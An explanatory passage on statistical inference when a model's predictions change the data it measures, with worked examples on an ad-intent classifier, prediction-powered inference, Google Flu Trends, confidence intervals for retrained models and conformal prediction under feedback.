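Old error rates still give correct estimates if the rates haven't changed. If the true share of commercial queries had risen to 30% while the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would have flagged 30.5% of queries, and the formula would have correctly returned 30%. But the flagged share alone doesn't show whether the error rates have changed. A flagged share of 25.2% could mean that 23.8% of queries are commercial and the error rates are the same, or that 20% are commercial and the false positive rate has risen to 9%. To find out which, somebody has to label a fresh sample of queries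 by hand.

### Comparisons with the answer built in

The classifier labels queries as commercial partly by their click cost, so comparing the click costs of commercial and other queries is partly circular. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a long-run average click cost of $4.50, and chance puts each month's figure at either $4 or $5. If the classifier used only click cost, with a cut-off of $4.75, it would label about 500 of them commercial each month. Those 500 would cost $5 per click and the rest $4, even though all 1,000 have the same long-run average. An analyst can avoid this by using January's scores to form the groups and February's click costs to compare them. Both groups would then average about $4.50.

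That precaution doesn't remove the effect of the loop, because the loop changes what advertisers pay. In the constant-baseline example, the ads team's rule raises the click cost from $5.00 to $5.71 for a query with log-odds of 1 and lowers it from $1.67 to $0.95 for a query with log-odds of −1. The gap between the two grows from $3.33 to $4.76, or 43%. An analyst might conclude that advertisers now value commercial searches more, when only the ads team's software has changed.

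The $5.71 figure is correct as a measure of what advertisers pay, but it is 71 cents too high as a measure of what the searchers are worth to them. Labelling the queries by hand wouldn't correct this, since clicks on truly commercial queries have also become more expensive. The analyst would need prices from searches in which the ads team ignored the score.

The loop can also distort comparisons unrelated to price. Suppose people make 60% of commercial searches and 40% of other searches on phones, and that wrongly flagged queries come from phones as often as other non-commercial ones. In the first period, 82% of the flagged queries are truly commercial, and the phone share of the flagged group is about 16 percentage points higher than that of the unflagged group. By the third period, only 71% of the flagged queries are commercial, and the gap has shrunk to about 14 points. Commercial and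 other searchers would seem to the analyst to be growing more alike, although the true gap stayed at 20 points.

### Combining many predictions with a few labels

An analyst will usually have far fewer hand labels than predictions. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. Zhang and colleagues describe it as having two parts, an estimate from the predictions and a correction from a small set of true labels. For a simple average, this means

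$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for all items} + \text{average of (label} - \text{prediction) for labelled items}$$

In the third period, the classifier flags 25.2% of the queries. Suppose the analyst picks 2,000 queries at random and has people label each one as commercial or not. On average, the sample will contain 144 queries that the classifier wrongly flagged and 40 commercial queries that it missed. The label minus the prediction is −1 for each wrong flag, +1 for each miss and 0 for everything else, so it averages (40 − 144)/2,000, or −5.2%. Adding this to 25.2% gives the true share of commercial queries, 20%.

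The standard error of this estimate is about 0.67 percentage points. With the 2,000 labels alone, it would be 0.89 points, and the analyst would need about 3,600 labels to reduce it to 0.67. In the first period, when the classifier made fewer mistakes, combining its predictions with 2,000 labels would have been as precise as using about 5,400 labels alone. The loop therefore makes the predictions less useful, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

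If the false positive rate rose above about 20%, this simple version would be less precise than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. As the predictions get worse, the weight shrinks and the labels count for more. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that PPI++ intervals are never wider than those from ordinary methods.

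The method depends on the labels being right for the purpose, and the loop makes that harder in several ways:

- The labels must come from the same period as the predictions. With the first period's labels, the correction would be −2% instead of −5.2%, and the estimate for the third period would be 23.2%.
- The analyst must choose the queries at random, or know each one's chance of selection. If people judge only flagged queries, they will find the false positives but none of the misses.
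- The people judging must not see the scores, and preferably not the results page either. The ads team's rule puts more ads in the running for high-scoring queries, and a page full of ads could persuade a judge that a query is commercial.
- The builders must not have trained the classifier on the same examples, because it will probably make fewer mistakes on those than on new ones.

### Google Flu Trends

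Google Flu Trends is a well-known forecast that went wrong, it seems partly because Google changed its own product. Launched in 2008, it used counts of flu-related searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. These counts were available a week or two before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). David Lazer and colleagues examined the forecast's errors in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure.

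Google Flu Trends also had weaknesses unrelated to changes in Google's search engine. Google searched 50 million terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, rise in winter just as flu does. The original model also missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. News coverage may also have raised the estimates, since healthy people may search for flu symptoms after reading about an epidemic. But Lazer and colleagues point out that a media panic in one winter can't explain more than two years of high estimates.

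They think changes to the search engine are a more likely cause of those persistent errors. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, so a person who asked a general question about flu might be led to search for treatments too. In 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough or fever, which may have prompted more searches about how to tell flu from a cold. The same number of sick people could then produce more flu-related searches, and a model with the old weights would estimate more flu.

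The timing fits this explanation, but Lazer and colleagues couldn't test it directly. Google could have done so by withholding the suggestions from a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users searched for flu. Unlike in the commercial-intent loop, Google didn't add the suggestions in response to the flu estimates, so adding noise to the published estimates wouldn't have helped test the explanation. The result for an analyst is much the same, because in both cases the company changed the relation between the feature and what it is supposed to measure.

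The flu forecasters did have one advantage, because the CDC kept publishing correct figures, though a little late. One week's error helped to predict the next week's, so Google could have used recent errors to adjust its estimates. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from CDC reports a few weeks old worked better than Google Flu Trends, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. The CDC's figures could have served the same purpose as hand labels in prediction-powered inference.

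### Confidence intervals for a retrained model

Some analysts use the model's weights, for example, to learn how strongly a feature is related to an outcome. They usually report a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that should capture the right value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual formulas assume that the data don't depend on earlier estimates. This assumption fails when the owners retrain a model on data it has influenced, because a chance error in one round changes the data in the next.

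Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, were the first to work out confidence intervals for this situation, and Gao and colleagues extended their results. For a model with one weight, suppose that changing the deployed weight by 1 changes the next retrained weight by $r$. If $V_t$ is the variance of the weight after round $t$ and $v$ is the ordinary sampling variance of one round, then

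$$V_{t+1} = r^2\,V_t + v, \qquad \text{which settles at } \frac{v}{1-r^2}$$

An analyst who treats each round as a separate study uses only $v$, so their interval is too narrow. The formula gives these long-run results.

| Response $r$ | True standard error relative to the usual one | How often a "95%" interval is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 94% |
| 0.57 | 1.22 | 89% |
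| 0.9 | 2.3 | 61% |

Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated loan market. The lender charges more when it predicts a higher risk of default, and higher rates deter safe borrowers more than risky ones, so the model changes who applies. In the version with strong feedback, $r$ was about 0.57 near the stable model, and each round supplied 10,000 new borrowers. After 20 rounds, the usual 95% interval contained the weight it was meant to estimate in 88.8% of 10,000 simulations, which is almost exactly the rate the formula predicts. The corrected interval contained it in 94.7%.

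Stopping after the first fit causes a much larger error. The usual interval calculated from that fit contained the best weight for the data collected so far in 95% of simulations, but it contained the performatively stable weight in only 4.4%. Although the interval was narrow and correctly calculated, it usually missed the stable weight because the market changed once the lender used the model.

With weaker feedback, correcting for inherited errors made almost no difference, but stopping the retraining too soon still did. Gao and colleagues also simulated a programme that gives extra support to students with low predicted grades, and a system that learns when a language model should use a slower way of answering. Intervals from a single fit contained the stable model in 80% and 85% of those simulations, respectively. After enough retraining, the usual intervals did as well as those corrected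 for inherited errors.

The theory assumes that each round brings a large, fresh sample, that the data depend only on the current model, and that they respond smoothly and weakly enough for retraining to settle. The ads team's threshold rule could violate the smoothness assumption. Unless the owner already knows how the data respond, estimating $r$ also requires deploying a slightly altered version of the model for each weight and collecting new data under each version. A model with ten weights needs ten extra deployments for each estimate.

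Zhang and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, no well-behaved method can estimate the retrained weights more precisely in large samples. They also studied how to estimate the performatively optimal model, which requires assuming a form for the model's influence on the data, such as a straight line. In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained their target about as often as they should, even when the true response was curved. But that target was the model that would be optimal if the response were a straight line, which could be some way from the truly optimal one.

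Prediction-powered inference can make confidence intervals narrower here too. Li and colleagues combined a small labelled dataset with a much larger set of predictions, and Gao and colleagues recalculated the weight on the predictions in every round. The labelled data must still be collected under the model in use at the time.

None of these intervals shows whether the stable model is good. With enough data, an analyst could precisely estimate the weights of a model that, as in the intensive-care example, causes the deaths it predicts.

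### Prediction intervals for individual cases

A forecaster may instead want a range for a new case, such as the number of times people will type a query next month. Conformal prediction is a popular way to get one because it works with any model. The forecaster sets aside, say, 99 cases that the model hasn't seen and sorts the model's errors on them by size. If the 90th smallest error is 120 searches, the range for a new query is the forecast plus or minus 120. This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true number if the new case comes from the same process as the 99.

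Deploying a model can change that process. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what it takes for the intervals to be right once retraining has settled. They measure feedback by its sensitivity $L$, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of distance between two deployed models. If the current model is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the stable one, and the forecaster sets a 90% interval using fresh data collected under the current model, then

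$$\text{chance of being right at the stable model} \ge 90\% - L\varepsilon$$

For example, if $L$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the chance is at least 88%.

The amount of data needed to get close enough to the stable model rises steeply with $L$. Suppose the rate of some outcome is $a + L\theta$, where $\theta$ is the predicted rate. The stable prediction is then $a/(1-L)$, so when $L$ is 0.9, an error of 1 percentage point in estimating $a$ becomes an error of 10 points in the stable prediction. To offset this, the forecaster has to estimate $a$ ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as much data. In general, the data needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, which is a factor of 4 when $L$ is 0.5 and about 11 when it is 0.7.

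The increase was smaller in Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, because part of the data requirement didn't depend on feedback. Their fitted line implies that, to keep the error rate within 2 percentage points of its target, a forecaster would need about 200 cases without feedback, 525 when $L$ is 0.5 and 1,290 when $L$ is 0.7.

When $L$ is 1 or more, they prove that no method can guarantee useful intervals in every situation. For example, an event might happen 0.1 percentage points more often than the model predicts in one world and 0.1 points less often in another. If the model predicts 50%, the event happens 50.1% of the time in the first world and 49.9% in the second. Repeated retraining pushes the prediction up to 99.9% in the first world and down to 0.1% in the second. At a prediction of 50%, it takes about a million observations to tell the two worlds apart, and however many the forecaster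 collects, some smaller gap would be too small to detect. Until the forecaster can tell the worlds apart, a safe forecast must allow both for the event happening and for it not happening.

This result describes the worst case, so some strong loops may still allow useful intervals. The value of $L$ depends on how one measures the distance between models. Expressing that distance in percentage points instead of fractions would make $L$ 100 times smaller, so an owner can compare an estimate of $L$ with 1 only if it uses the same units as the theorem. The guarantee is an average over the whole population, so the intervals could be wrong much more often for some groups than others.

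Well-calibrated probabilities are easier to get than useful intervals. Mahrous and Di Pietro discuss a 2025 proof by Juan Perdomo that a model's probabilities can match the observed rates across many groups, no matter how strong the feedback is. The proof is consistent with their own result, because a prediction of 50% can be perfectly calibrated without ruling out either outcome.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a test with real credit records and simulated borrowers who changed their features in response to the model. As the borrowers responded more strongly, the coverage of intervals based on the original records fell well below the 90% target. Retraining the model and then setting the intervals with fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals noticeably wider.

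An interval for the frozen commercial-intent classifier is therefore unreliable if it is based on data from before the ads team used the scores. The builders would have to recalculate the interval with new labels after each refresh until the scores settled.

### What to record and check

Before interpreting a trend in the predictions, an analyst needs records showing the version of the weights, the dates of the feature data, the threshold, and the scores exactly as the builders published them. Scores recalculated later can't replace the published ones because, as with Zillow's revised history of its estimates, they may differ from what people acted on at the time.

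The analyst also needs a list of the systems that use the scores, with the date each began using them and the rule it follows. If the number of commercial queries starts to rise at the first refresh after the ads team adopts the classifier, the feedback loop is an obvious possible cause. The dates alone can't prove it, because the team might have launched its new rule just before a holiday season, which could also explain the rise.

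Hand labels can show whether the growth is real, and choosing the sample carefully makes the estimate more precise. In the third period, the analyst could have people judge random samples of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged queries. They would find that about 71.4% of the flagged queries and 2.7% of the unflagged ones are commercial. Weighting these figures by group size gives 0.252 × 71.4% + 0.748 × 2.7%, or 20%. The standard error is about 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for the simple random sample. If the analyst had done the same in the first period, the estimated change between the two periods would have a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, which is precise enough to show that the apparent rise of 3.2 points isn't real.

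Some conclusions depend only on the order of the scores. A sales team choosing which 500 queries to study first can use scores that are all too extreme, as long as the loop has kept the queries in the right order. An analyst could also define the commercial group as the top 20% of queries by score. This would prevent false growth, but it would also hide real growth, because the group would always contain 20,000 of the 100,000 queries.

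The order can change if the loop affects some queries more than others, as in the earlier example of two videos, or if the ads team acts on a threshold. The analyst can check for this by calculating the AUC on the same 2,000 hand labels and comparing it with the AUC from before the ads team began to use the scores.
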